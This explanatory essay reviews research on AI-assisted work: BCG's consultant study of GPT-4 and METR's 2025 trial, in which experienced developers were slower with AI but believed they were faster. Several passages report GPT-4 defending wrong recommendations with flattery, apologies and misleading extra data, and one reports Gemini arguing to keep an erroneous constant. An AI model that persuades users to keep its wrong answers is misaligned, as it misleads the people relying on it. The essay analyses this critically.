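On the clothing case, the consultants who changed the AI's text least wrote the least persuasive notes. This seems to conflict with BCG's earlier account of the shoe task, in which answers got worse as consultants departed from GPT-4's draft. Both findings can be true if cyborgs kept asking for improvements and then copied a later, better reply. Candelon and colleagues warn companies that a cyborg's final text may look as lightly edited as a self-automator's.

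The rate of self-automation in other settings is unknown. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that 27% may be an underestimate for office work in general, because these consultants were diligent and knew researchers were watching. The figure could also be too high, because the client was invented and people may take more care when a real company will act on their advice.

### What happened when consultants questioned GPT-4

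The study of persuasion concerns 72 consultants who used the chat to try to check whether GPT-4's output was right. Walsh reports that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts. That total probably covers the full sample, which Stackpole (2026) gives as 244 in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, because 72 consultants would have had to write about 60 prompts each in a task that took those with AI roughly half an hour. If the 72 were the only ones who tried to check an answer in the chat, about 70% of the consultants never did so.

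The consultants checked facts, pointed out inconsistencies, or disagreed and proposed an alternative. The researchers then coded GPT-4's replies for persuasive tactics. According to a briefing for companies by Brandon Sneider (2026), they found 14 and grouped them under Aristotle's three kinds of appeal. Appeals to credibility included apologising, showing effort and correcting a detail while keeping the conclusion. Appeals to logic included comparisons, extra data and unrequested economic indicators. Appeals to emotion included praising the user and writing as "we".

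In the invented school-uniform example, GPT-4 recommends the children's brand because its sales grew fastest. The consultant remembers from the interview that the uniform contract behind that growth ends this year, and asks whether the growth will last.

GPT-4's reply typically kept the recommendation and added material to support it. In this example, it might add a table comparing all three brands and a projection of future sales. The table's figures come from the same spreadsheet and contain no information about the contract, though the table looks like new evidence. A projection that assumes past growth will continue repeats the mistake.

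Walsh reports that when consultants objected again, the replies turned to apologies, flattery and assurances of effort. One reply included "You are correct in your assessment." Another apologised for the confusion and then suggested that the user had not supplied any financial data. In the invented case, GPT-4 might respond to another objection by thanking the consultant for raising the contract, calling it a manageable risk and recommending the children's brand again.

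When the consultant objected again, GPT-4's replies combined a wider mix of tactics, including claims to credibility, restated arguments and friendlier language. By then the consultant had several pages supporting the children's brand and one sentence from an interview against it, and could reopen the documents, overrule GPT-4 or accept its answer. Candelon and colleagues report that cyborgs who asked GPT-4 to check its own work sometimes accepted its confident justification of a wrong answer.

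The published accounts do not give the number of the 72 consultants who abandoned a correct view, or kept a wrong one, after questioning GPT-4. That number matters more than the number of tactics. Sneider goes further, writing that the people who push hardest are the most likely to be overwhelmed into accepting the answer. To support that, the study would need acceptance rates for people who pushed a lot and people who pushed a little. Even then, those who kept pushing might differ in other ways from those who stopped.

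Downes (2026), a writer on education and technology, doubts that the case has a correct answer. This is his weakest objection, because the great majority of the consultants without AI chose the same one of three brands, which would be very unlikely if the documents didn't favour it. He argues more convincingly that a language model asked to validate an answer will defend it as a person would, and that the researchers' name for this, "persuasion bombing", is a loaded term. Extra data and a restated argument would count as a helpful explanation if the recommendation were right. To show that GPT-4 responded badly to challenges, the researchers would need to compare its replies when it was right with those when it was wrong.

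The explanation for the behaviour is also uncertain. Lifshitz told Walsh that systems like GPT-4 are designed for "adoption and stickiness". The chat records cannot show which part of GPT-4's training produced its responses. They also come from one model with its default settings, so its behaviour can't be compared with that of other models or settings.

### Why GPT-4's defence was not an independent check

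Whatever the right name for the replies, they gave consultants little information about whether the recommendation was correct. A check is useful only if right and wrong answers tend to get different results. In terms of odds,

$$\text{odds after the check} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

Suppose that a consultant thinks a recommendation is equally likely to be right or wrong, and that GPT-4, when asked, defends 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. If it defends this one, the probability that the recommendation is right rises from 50% to only 51%. If the consultant instead checks the recommendation against the interviews, and 95% of right answers but only 20% of wrong ones pass that check, a recommendation that passes is about 83% likely to be right. These rates are invented, but they show why a long,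 confident defence can be very weak evidence that an answer is right.

GPT-4's defence of its answers was probably a weak check, because it wrote each new reply with its earlier recommendation already in the conversation and used the same documents it had misread the first time. Asking whether it was sure added no information about the case. A model that gave way whenever anyone objected would be an equally weak check, because it would abandon right answers too.

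Questions in the chat can still help if they bring in new information. For example, a consultant could ask GPT-4 to list every interview remark that might change the meaning of the sales figures, compare that list with the documents, and then decide for themselves whether the recommendation still held.

Walsh passes on the researchers' advice to check facts outside the chat and to use other AI systems as critics. A second system has no earlier answer of its own to defend, but it may make the same mistake. GPT-4 had failed this case in advance tests, so another copy of it would have been a poor critic. Agreement between the two on a wrong answer could even increase over-reliance, as it did for the teams in *AI, Take the Wheel*.

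### Newer models

Research on more recent models has mostly measured persuasion in other settings. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* reports experiments in which 76,977 people talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing the prompt made them up to 27% more persuasive. Using larger models or personalising messages made less difference. The successful methods worked by getting models to present a lot of information quickly. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate.

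That resembles the unrequested tables and figures in the BCG chats, so the pattern is less likely to be specific to GPT-4. But the participants were forming opinions on political issues, not working as professionals to find a mistake in an analysis. The study also did not test how models respond when a user who has the right answer challenges the model's wrong one.

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, Moody describes later studies in which conversations averaged 14 minutes. He doubts that most people would give an opposing view that much sincere attention in daily life. A consultant working on a case with an AI might easily give one that much attention.

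These results don't show how often a current model would defend a wrong business recommendation, or how often a consultant would believe it. To find out, researchers could give professionals a mix of right and wrong AI answers and randomly assign them to question the AI, check the source documents or do neither. They could then count both the wrong answers people accepted and the right ones they abandoned to see whether either kind of checking helps.

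## Experienced programmers in METR's 2025 trial

METR's trial is a more direct test than BCG's of whether skilled people can judge how much AI helps them, because the programmers forecast its effect before every task.

METR is a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do and the dangers they might pose. Its earlier tests mostly used self-contained tasks that a computer could grade. In the Complex Systems podcast episode *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, Becker says the team wanted tasks as close to real work as possible.

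Several earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers faster, but Becker and colleagues saw problems with those experiments' methods. In one, programmers built a very basic web server, and those with AI were 56% faster. Few programmers do such work for a living, and the AI had probably seen many similar programs in training. Other experiments used real work but counted lines of code or the number of changes people submitted. AI can raise both counts even if no more work gets done, because it may write longer code and people can split the same work into smaller changes. METR therefore had programmers define each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it, and measured how long the task took.

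### The programmers and their projects

The 16 participants worked on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Their projects included scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, and the main compiler for the programming language Haskell. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. The average participant had contributed to their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it.

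METR recruited developers through its own contacts, online forums and emails to active contributors. Of the 51 who filled in a first survey, it kept about 20 who knew their project well and had time to take part. Some of these left early for unrelated reasons. METR also stopped collecting work from three others, two because their projects had paused and one because they had used AI on many tasks where it was not allowed.

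Almost all the participants (93%) had used tools like ChatGPT before, but only 44% had used Cursor. METR paid for Cursor subscriptions and trained each developer in a 30-minute call. To pass the training, they had to get Cursor to edit a file in their own project, accept the change and then undo it. The trial ran from February to June 2025, and the developers did most of the tasks in February and March.

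METR paid $150 an hour, however fast the developers worked. Becker and colleagues decided against a bonus for each finished task because it might have led developers to split up their work or lower their standards. Hourly pay removes one reason to hurry, but it does so both with and without AI, so it can't easily explain why work with AI was slower. Ruby Bloom, a participant who works on the code of the web forum LessWrong, writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that the money went to their employer and that they had too much else to do to work slowly on purpose.

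### One task from start to finish

One task came from stdlib, a large JavaScript library, where a function that splits text into sentences had a bug. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", it returned three sentences, two of which were just an exclamation mark.

The developer described the bug and predicted that fixing it would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. METR also asked developers to rate how familiar they were with each type of task and how much documentation they would have to look up.

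Each developer sent METR a list of such tasks, ideally at least ten, with none longer than about two hours. METR then flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. The sentence bug was assigned to the AI-disallowed condition, so the developer could use a search engine but no generative AI. Developers worked through their lists in any order and usually recorded their screens.

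The developer submitted the code as a pull request, a proposed change that another contributor usually reviews before it becomes part of the project. The developer recorded 24 minutes of work before the review and none after it.

METR counted only active work. If a reviewer took three days to reply and then asked for changes that took 20 minutes, the developer added 20 minutes to the task's total. If METR had left out this later work, code that someone produced quickly with AI but had to repair after the review would have looked like a success.

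The sentence bug took less than half the time the developer had forecast. That doesn't show what difference AI would have made, because nobody fixed the same bug with AI.

### From recorded times to a 19% slowdown

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI disallowed. Becker and colleagues define the change in time taken as

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI disallowed}} - 1.$$

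Applying this formula directly to the recorded times gives +34%. But the tasks assigned to the AI-allowed condition by coin flip were slightly harder. Before the flips, the developers forecast that these tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the AI-disallowed tasks. A difference of this size often arises by chance, but it makes work with AI look slower than it was.

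To correct for it, the researchers in effect compared tasks that the developers had expected to take equally long without AI. They did this with a log-linear regression, which fits the equation

$$\log T = \alpha + \beta \cdot \text{AI} + \delta \log F + \text{error}.$$

Here *T* is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer was allowed to use it and 0 otherwise, and *F* is the forecast for the task without AI. The term with *F* accounts for how hard the task looked in advance, and *β* captures the difference that allowing AI made. Because the equation uses logarithms, *β* describes a percentage change in time and not a fixed number of minutes. A change of 19% on a ten-minute task therefore counts the same as a change of 19% on a four-hour task. The estimate of *β* is about 0.174, which gives

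$$S = e^{0.174} - 1 \approx +19\%.$$

By a rough calculation, most of the correction comes from the difficulty of the tasks. The AI-allowed tasks looked about 9% longer in advance, and dividing 1.34 by 1.09 leaves a slowdown of about 23%. The last few points of the correction probably come from the logarithms, which reduce the influence of a handful of very long tasks.

Using the forecasts this way doesn't bias the result, even if they were poor. The developers made them before the coin flip, so its outcome could not have affected them.

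The 95% confidence interval runs from +2% to +39%, or between 61 and 83 minutes with AI allowed for a task that takes an hour without it. The interval describes the uncertainty for these 16 developers, whom METR did not choose at random from any larger group. It became somewhat wider when the researchers also allowed for the chance that they could have recruited different developers.

The estimate depends on the developers' own time records, so Becker and colleagues checked them against the screen recordings. For the tasks they could check, the slowdown was 24% based on the developers' records and 25% based on the length of the recordings.

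Another 27 tasks had not been through review when the trial ended. The researchers assumed that each would have needed the average amount of work after review for its condition. To test this, they added an hour to each unreviewed task in one condition and nothing to those in the other. The slowdown was 14% or 23%, depending on which condition got the extra hour. This was a severe test because the average work after review was only 15 minutes with AI allowed and 9 minutes without.

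### What the programmers and outside experts believed

Before the results were known, METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict them. The table converts everyone's beliefs into minutes with AI for a task that takes an hour without it.

| | Change in time taken | Time for a 60-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | −38% | 37 minutes |
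| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured effect | +19% | 71 minutes |

The experts had read a detailed description of the trial, including a list of the projects and the number of developers who had used AI tools before. METR offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate answer. Under its payment formula, someone who predicted a 39% reduction would have earned about $18. The experts' predictions were less accurate than the developers' forecasts, though the developers knew the tasks and the code.

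The developers' figure of −24% is the difference between their summed forecasts for all 246 tasks with AI and without it. For the estimate after the trial, the researchers averaged the developers' answers to the exit survey, giving more weight to those who had completed more tasks. METR held the exit interviews between a day and about six weeks after each developer's last task.

Working with AI on real tasks for weeks therefore moved the average belief by only four percentage points, when it would have taken 43 to match the measured effect. Even the four points may not reflect learning, because one question was about single tasks and the other was about the whole trial.

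#### What exactly the developers got wrong

The 48 minutes in the table is a conversion, and no developer remembered a 71-minute task as having taken 48. They had written down the times themselves. A developer who knows that a task took 71 minutes and believes that AI cut the time by 20% must think that it would have taken

$$\frac{71}{0.80} \approx 89 \text{ minutes}$$

without AI, when the true figure is 60.

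Patrick McKenzie, who interviewed Becker for Complex Systems, suggests that AI changed the developers' ability to recall how many hours they had worked. That may have contributed to their misjudgment if they answered the exit survey without checking their records. But those records matched the screen recordings well, so the developers had not lost track of time while working. Developers who did check their records would still have had to guess how long the same tasks would have taken without AI.

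Tasks in the trial took 2.0 hours on average, and the raw average was 34% higher when AI was allowed. This implies averages of about 100 minutes for tasks without AI and 135 minutes for tasks where it was allowed.

| | Average forecast for the condition it landed in | Approximate actual average |
|---|---|---|
| AI-disallowed tasks | 106 minutes | 100 minutes |
| AI-allowed tasks | 87 minutes | 135 minutes |

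The developers' forecasts for working without AI were about right on average, but tasks where AI was allowed took roughly 55% longer than the 87 minutes the developers had expected. Nearly all of their error was in forecasting work with AI. Yu, Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern in their online experiment.

In principle, the developers could have noticed from their records that AI might be slowing them down, because the AI-allowed tasks took longer on average than the 116 minutes they had forecast for doing them without AI. But no developer could have learned much from their own tasks, because each completed between 1 and 15 with AI allowed and the times varied widely. After the trial, METR gave Bloom an individual estimate of AI's effect, with an interval from 40% faster to 200% slower. The researchers estimated that 75% of the developers were slower with AI, but most of the individual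 estimates are probably about as uncertain as Bloom's.

### Predicting a task's length and predicting AI's effect

The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for AI-allowed tasks, using the forecast with AI, and 0.59 for AI-disallowed tasks, using the forecast without AI. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Based on the squared correlations, the forecasts accounted for about 41% and 35% of the variation in task times, respectively.

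These figures are compatible with a forecast that got the direction of AI's effect wrong, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer knows that four tasks would take 30, 60, 120 and 240 minutes without AI. They forecast that each will take 0.76 times as long with AI, but each takes 1.19 times as long.

| Time without AI | Forecast with AI | Actual time with AI | Expected saving | Actual loss |
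|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 22.8 | 35.7 | 7.2 | 5.7 |
| 60 minutes | 45.6 | 71.4 | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| 120 minutes | 91.2 | 142.8 | 28.8 | 22.8 |
| 240 minutes | 182.4 | 285.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |

The forecasts correlate perfectly with the actual times, because every actual time is the forecast multiplied by the same number, 1.19/0.76, or about 1.57. Multiplying by a positive number doesn't change a correlation:

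$$\text{corr}(X,\, cX) = 1 \quad \text{for any } c > 0.$$

Yet the developer is wrong about AI's effect on all four tasks. They expect to finish the list in 5 hours and 42 minutes with AI, but they need almost 9 hours. Without AI, they would have needed seven and a half hours.

Differences in length between tasks are much larger than the effect of AI. The longest task in the example takes eight times as long as the shortest, while AI adds only 19% to each. Someone who knows the code well can therefore predict most of the variation in task times without knowing how AI affects them, so a person's good record of planning their work is weak evidence that they can tell when to use AI.

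#### Knowing where AI helps more

The developers had some sense of which tasks suited AI better. Becker and colleagues divided the tasks into three groups by how much time the developers expected AI to save. Allowing AI did not slow developers down on tasks where they had forecast a saving of about a third or more, but it slowed them down increasingly on tasks with smaller forecast savings.

Suppose a developer expects AI to cut the time for writing tests by 40% and the time for fixing an old part of the code by 10%. If AI makes no difference to the tests and makes the fix take 30% longer, the developer has ranked the tasks correctly but will still lose time by using AI wherever they expect any saving.

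This evidence is weaker than the main result. Each group contains about a third of the tasks, and Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably. Some of the pattern may also come from differences between developers. If developers who were good at using AI also forecast larger savings, the groups would differ even if nobody could tell which of their own tasks suited AI.

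### How far the result extends

The trial provides stronger evidence that the developers overestimated AI than that AI slowed them down. The estimated 19% increase in task time is about 2.2 standard errors from zero but about 5 from the 20% decrease the developers believed AI had produced. Even if the true increase were only 2%, the lower end of the confidence interval, they would have been wrong by 22 percentage points.

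In an essay on how it presented the trial, METR writes that for this reason it considered playing down the slowdown and giving the main chart a title about developers overestimating AI. It also thought the misjudgement was more likely than the exact slowdown to hold in other settings. It kept the slowdown in the title because it trusted the measurement and did not want its own views about AI to decide which result people saw.

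Becker said on Complex Systems that he isn't sure people are systematically too optimistic about AI, because the experiment was fairly small, but that their reports of how much it speeds them up are "unreliable". That is a reasonable reading of a trial with 16 developers. Where AI does save a lot of time, people might judge the savings correctly or even underestimate them.

The slowdown itself is harder to generalise. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a 2026 reanalysis, treats the trial as one of many that researchers could have run with other programmers and projects. It borrows estimates from medicine and economics of how much results vary between trials. On that basis, the probability that AI slowed programmers down on average across such settings is only 71% to 79%. This range depends heavily on whether medical and economic trials are a good guide to how much AI's effects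 vary, which nobody can check with a single trial.

Becker and colleagues caution that their participants and projects are not typical, so the trial doesn't show that AI fails to speed up most software developers. Their results are consistent with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The trial also provides no evidence about work other than programming.

One commenter on *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* argued that AI is more likely to slow programmers down than speed them up, except for the least competent ones doing routine work. The trial can't establish that, because METR deliberately chose people who knew their code extremely well. In the same discussion, one of the trial's authors rejected the claim that AI broadly slows programmers down.

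Even for these 16 developers, the slowdown is an average. Becker and colleagues do not claim that AI slowed every task, and their estimates suggest that some developers were faster with it. They also do not rule out that the same tools could have saved time with better prompts, project-specific adjustments or much more practice.

They also thought more reliable models might soon speed up experienced developers on large projects they know well. In preliminary tests on tasks from some of the trial's projects, AI agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution without help, but they left out documentation and tests or broke the project's style rules. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools.

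## Why the programmers were slower and did not notice

To find out where the extra time went, METR paid people with programming experience to watch the developers' screen recordings and label each activity to within about ten seconds. They labelled 128 recordings totaling 143 hours, or 29% of the developers' working time. METR dropped 54 recordings because the developer had used AI against the rules, the video was faulty, or its length differed by more than 20% from the time the developer had reported. That left 84 hours of work on 74 tasks, 44 with AI allowed and 30 without.

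### Where the time went

When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for replies and reviewing the output. Their screens were also idle somewhat more often. Becker and colleagues put waiting at about 4% of the time and reviewing and cleaning up AI output at about 9%, or roughly three and six minutes of an average 68-minute recording.

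The percentage of time spent on each activity can mislead because tasks took longer with AI. Suppose a developer spends 15 minutes of a 60-minute task on testing. If AI stretches the task to 71 minutes and testing still takes 15, its share falls from 25% to 21%. Newman (2025), in *Not So Fast*, accounts for this and concludes that testing took about as long in both conditions, while idle time rose considerably. Developers saved some time on coding and research, but prompting, waiting and reviewing took more time than they saved.

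Some of the idle time may have come from waiting for the AI. One developer told METR that he went on X while it worked, though another said he never waited more than about 20 seconds. Ruben Bloom, the LessWrong developer, describes opening Facebook or X while a prompt ran and staying there long after it had finished. He did this less during the trial than in his ordinary work. He later discovered that Cursor could ring a bell when a reply was ready.

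The labellers started with the shortest recordings, so the sample leaves out much of the longer work. The average task in the trial took almost twice as long as the average labelled task. The researchers told Newman that many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing. The labelled recordings are therefore a better guide to how AI changed routine work than to what went wrong on the worst tasks.

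Developers in a more recent survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), described some of the same changes. They reported that when they used AI, they searched documentation less, had less deep focus, and switched between tasks more. They reported little change in writing original code, whereas METR's recordings show developers spending less time on it. The studies covered different people, so this difference doesn't prove that the survey answers were wrong.

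### What probably slowed them down

METR listed 21 possible causes of the slowdown and looked for evidence on each in surveys, interviews, recordings and subsets of the tasks. It judged five likely to have contributed and six unlikely, and could not settle the other ten. METR calls the analysis speculative because it did not vary any of these causes at random, and because splitting 246 tasks into subsets leaves few in each.

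Unreliable output is the best documented of the five factors. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. All of them said they had to modify AI code, 56% said they often made major changes, and 75% said they read every line. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all the changes and wrote the code himself.

The programmers were slower partly because the AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. One developer compared it to a new contributor who doesn't know where in the code to make a change. Another said a certain line had to stay because of an odd case involving older data, which the model had never seen.

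Domenic Denicola, who maintains jsdom, a JavaScript imitation of much of a web browser, had similar problems even with conventions that were visible in the code. The AI wrote tests that did not follow the style of the many examples in neighbouring folders. Google's Gemini also added a numeric constant that is not in the current web standard, apparently because older parts of the standard had constants like it. When Denicola objected, Gemini generated arguments for keeping it, much as GPT-4 had done for its recommendations to the BCG consultants.

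METR also attributes the slowdown to the size and age of the projects, though the evidence for this is weaker. Developers said AI did poorly on large files and complicated changes, and one said it had introduced as many errors as it fixed. Earlier experiments that found time savings mostly used small new programs, but they also differed from METR's trial in other ways.

AI slowed the developers down more on tasks they knew well and could do from memory. METR judged familiarity from the developers' comments and, for the second half of the trial, from ratings they gave each task in advance. On unfamiliar work, AI sometimes helped a great deal. A developer who had never used Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when someone saves changes to a project, estimated that the task would have taken three more hours without AI.

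#### How familiarity and unreliability combine

A simple model shows why the same tool might slow down an expert and speed up a newcomer. Suppose a developer could do a job by hand in *H* minutes but tries AI first. Prompting, waiting and reviewing take *c* minutes. With probability *p* the output is usable after *r* minutes of repairs, and otherwise the developer throws it away and does the job by hand. Trying AI saves time on average only if

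$$c + p\,r + (1-p)\,H < H, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{c}{H-r}.$$

This example uses invented values of *c* = 10 and *r* = 8, and sets *p* at 44%, close to the share of suggestions that the developers in METR's study accepted.

| Time by hand | Average time when trying AI first | Change in time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 24.7 minutes | +24% |
| 30 minutes | 30.3 minutes | +1% |
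| 60 minutes | 47.1 minutes | −21% |

The AI is equally reliable in all three rows. The person who needs only 20 minutes loses time because good output saves them little and a failed attempt still wastes ten minutes. In practice, a newcomer would also take longer to review and repair the code, so the advantage in the last row is probably too large.

The remaining factor is the developers' over-optimism about AI. It can explain why they kept using AI when it wasn't saving them time, though not why a given attempt took so long. In the model, the developer in the first row would need usable output 83% of the time just to avoid losing time. Someone who believes the tool is that reliable will keep using it.

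### What METR could not settle, and what it ruled out

The experiment may have caused some of the slowdown by encouraging people to use AI too much. METR had told developers to use it only as much as they found helpful, but several said taking part had led them to overuse it. By Newman's count, developers who described their use as normal did 70 of the 246 tasks, those who said they were experimenting did 119, and those who used AI as much as possible did 57. The normal users were slowed down less, but AI still did not speed them up. The groups are too small for a firm comparison.

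Experimentation with the tool is one of the better reasons to doubt that the 19% slowdown describes these developers' everyday work. It casts less doubt on the finding that they misjudged AI, because developers who were experimenting still had to notice whether the tool was helping.

Developers may also have accepted slower work because it was easier. About 69% kept using Cursor after the trial, and Becker and colleagues doubt that all of them did so only because they had misjudged its speed. One developer said tasks took less effort with AI, but another noticed no difference. METR asked developers to rate the effort of every task from 1 to 5. Comparing those ratings for tasks with and without AI allowed would test this explanation more directly than the interviews and continued use that METR discusses.

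Developers may also have been slower because they did more on each task when AI made extra work easier. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour with AI allowed, but a difference that large could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.16), and longer code isn't necessarily better. Developers who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others, but they should have been slowed down more if extra work was the cause.

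METR found evidence against several simpler explanations:

- **An unfamiliar editor.** Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with it.
- **Unfinished tasks.** Developers failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with it. Among those who finished everything, the slowdown was 21%.
- **Outdated models.** Developers mostly used models that were among the best available at the time.

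METR also judged that rule-breaking, the way it measured time and its choice of statistical method were unlikely causes.

### Objections to the trial

#### Sixteen developers are too few

Sixteen people cannot represent all programmers. But the estimate for these developers comes from 246 randomly assigned tasks, and no one contributed more than 28 of them, so one unusual person is unlikely to have produced the result.

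The number of tasks is a bigger problem for claims about individuals. Quentin Anthony, another participant, was one of four who were faster with AI, taking 38% less time, according to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025). He doesn't think the others lacked skill. He thinks developers treat AI as a "magic bullet" and keep prompting because the answer always seems close. He limits the time he spends with a model, starts new chats often and chooses different models for different jobs.

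This is sensible advice, but his result is weak evidence for it. Suppose all 16 individual estimates were as uncertain as Bloom's, which ranged from 40% faster to 200% slower, and AI had really slowed every developer by 19%. By a rough calculation, about five would still appear faster, and the fastest would typically appear to have saved around 40% of their time. If the estimates were a quarter more precise, the fastest would still appear to have saved about 30%. Anthony may well have been faster with AI, but we would expect a figure like his in any trial of this size.

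#### The developers timed themselves

The comparison with the screen recordings showed that any difference in how people recorded their time when they used AI had almost no effect on the measured slowdown. Newman adds that the result was similar when the researchers used the time until a developer submitted the code for review, which doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of active work.

#### They had little experience with Cursor

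Willison suspected that the trial mainly showed how long it takes to learn to program with AI. Nate Rush, a METR researcher, replied that some earlier studies had found time savings among developers who had no more experience with their tools than METR's participants had. Nearly all of METR's participants also had experience with prompting, and most outside reviewers had considered that the skill that mattered until they learned of the slowdown.

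Unlike Willison, Denicola doubts that inexperience was a major cause of the slowdown, because he found the agent easy to learn. He had hardly used an AI agent before the trial, since he works on Google's Chrome browser and company policy kept him from using most outside AI coding tools in his job.

METR checked whether developers got faster with AI as they gained experience. The slowdown changed little when METR left out up to the first eight AI-allowed tasks each developer did, and it was similar across developers with up to about 50 hours of Cursor experience. Beyond 50 hours, the published chart shows a speedup of about 25%, but it comes from one developer. A second developer later told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. This developer was slower with AI, and including them brings the speedup for the over-50-hour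 group to about zero.

The data are therefore evidence against the idea that a few dozen hours of practice would have removed the slowdown, but we can learn almost nothing from them about the effect of hundreds of hours. Becker and colleagues point out that even a clear speedup among very experienced users would be hard to interpret, because those users might have become worse at working without AI.

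Preparation may matter more than practice. Bloom lost time repeatedly correcting the same small style violations, and could have avoided many of them by storing instructions for the AI. Denicola decided that writing such instructions wasn't worth the effort for a handful of tasks. It might be worth the effort for someone who used AI on the same project every day, because the instructions would apply to far more work.

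#### Hourly pay rewarded slow work

The programmers were paid by the hour in both conditions, but this might have slowed work with AI more, because AI creates pauses and people paid by the hour have less reason to cut them short. However, METR counted only active time, and most of the work was recorded. Denicola writes that the recording kept him from drifting to other things.

Developers may also have worked harder without AI to beat the machine. Newman argues this effect should have faded as the novelty wore off, and the data show no decline. The recording may still have made everyone more focused than usual. If people are normally more distracted when they work alone, AI might compare better with their everyday work than it did in the trial, but METR had no unrecorded control group to test this.

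#### A few long tasks could have distorted the average

Denicola wondered whether METR had been unlucky with his tasks. He had expected to spend 30 minutes speeding up a slow test and an hour writing a large batch of tests, but with AI each took more than four hours. Together, they took up 27% of his recorded time. But his forecasts for work without AI were also wrong, in both directions. One bug took 6 minutes instead of the 20 he expected, and an infrastructure task took 90 instead of 60. He concluded that he should trust the average over many tasks more than his doubts about a few.

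The trial's other data support him. When Becker and colleagues sorted the tasks in each condition from shortest to longest, those with AI allowed took longer at nearly every point in the ranking. If a few tasks that went very badly had caused the slowdown, ordinary tasks would have taken about as long with AI as without it. Harder tasks in the AI condition don't explain this well either, because the median forecast of how long a task would take without AI was almost the same in both conditions.

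#### The tasks and tools were too limited

Bloom mainly objects to how people use the result. Bloom kept some important or daunting tasks out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI, and also left out large, open-ended work that was hard to describe in advance. AI might have saved more time on these tasks than on the ones in the trial. Bloom could believe that AI had caused a slowdown in February 2025 but found it much harder to believe by July, because the models had improved so quickly. METR's later measurements support Bloom's warning against applying the figure to newer tools.

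Denicola accepts the slowdown but thinks it reflects a particular way of working, in which a developer guides a single AI through a single task. He would now write detailed instructions for several tasks and run an agent on each at the same time. If one agent got stuck for half an hour, he could review another's code instead of waiting.

### Why the developers may have missed the slowdown

METR measured the gap between the programmers' perceived and actual speed but ran no experiment to explain it. The possible explanations rest on participants' accounts and studies of other people, and more than one could be true.

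#### Mistaking less effort for less time

After their online experiment on the speedup illusion, Yu and colleagues suggested that work may seem to go faster when it feels easier. Effort and time were only weakly correlated in the experiment (0.26), so anyone who judged time by effort would often be wrong. But the experiment did not show that people do this. Those who predicted the task times had not done the tasks, so how the tasks felt could not have caused their mistake.

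In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026) looked for physical signs of lower effort by measuring students' brain activity, eye movements, heart rate and skin response while they programmed. One brain measure during the first task and blink rate during the second suggested that students were less mentally engaged when they used AI. The heart and skin measures did not distinguish working with AI from working without it, and the study did not test whether students mistook lower engagement for speed.

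Two studies of working engineers make this explanation less convincing, at least as a complete account. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed professionals over time and found that they continued to feel more productive with AI even as they reported more mental load and less absorption in their work. If they had judged their productivity by how easy the work felt, they should have felt less productive too. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), engineers' satisfaction with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had a correlation of only 0.34 with the time they thought it saved them. Nearly 400 of them were very satisfied although they reported saving just 30 minutes a week.

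People can like an AI tool without believing that it saves them much time. Denicola had more fun trying to get the AI to write repetitive tests with as little help as possible than writing them himself, but he added, "I don't think it was faster." He wrote that after METR had published its finding that AI slowed the programmers down, so he may not have separated enjoyment from speed so clearly while he was working.

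#### Forgetting to count the time spent on the AI

Developers may remember the time they spent coding and overlook the time they spent waiting, but judging from the recordings, this explains only a small part of why they underestimated the total. For a 71-minute task to seem like 48 minutes, a developer would have to overlook 23 minutes, or about a third of it. At the shares METR measured, waiting accounts for about 3 of those minutes, and reviewing and cleaning up the output for another 6. The other 14 or so would have to come from prompting, idling or something else. Waiting may have taken longer on the tasks missing from the labelled sample.

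The time spent writing prompts is a plausible explanation. In their larger set of online studies, Yu and colleagues found that people needed 86 seconds on average for a task with AI, although others had predicted 43. Writing the prompt took 49 of those seconds, and reading and using the reply took most of the rest. The prediction is close to the 37 seconds left after prompting, so the people making it may have forgotten to count the prompt. This is an inference from the averages, since nobody asked the participants what they had included.

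#### Remembering the successes

A developer may remember the day AI saved three hours more clearly than many small delays. This explanation fits Anthony's account of people who keep prompting in the hope of a sudden solution, but no one has tested it on METR's developers. Researchers could ask developers to estimate AI's effect on their speed after every task and again at the end of the trial. If selective memory caused the error, the final estimate should be more favourable to AI than the average of the earlier ones.

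#### Having nothing to compare with

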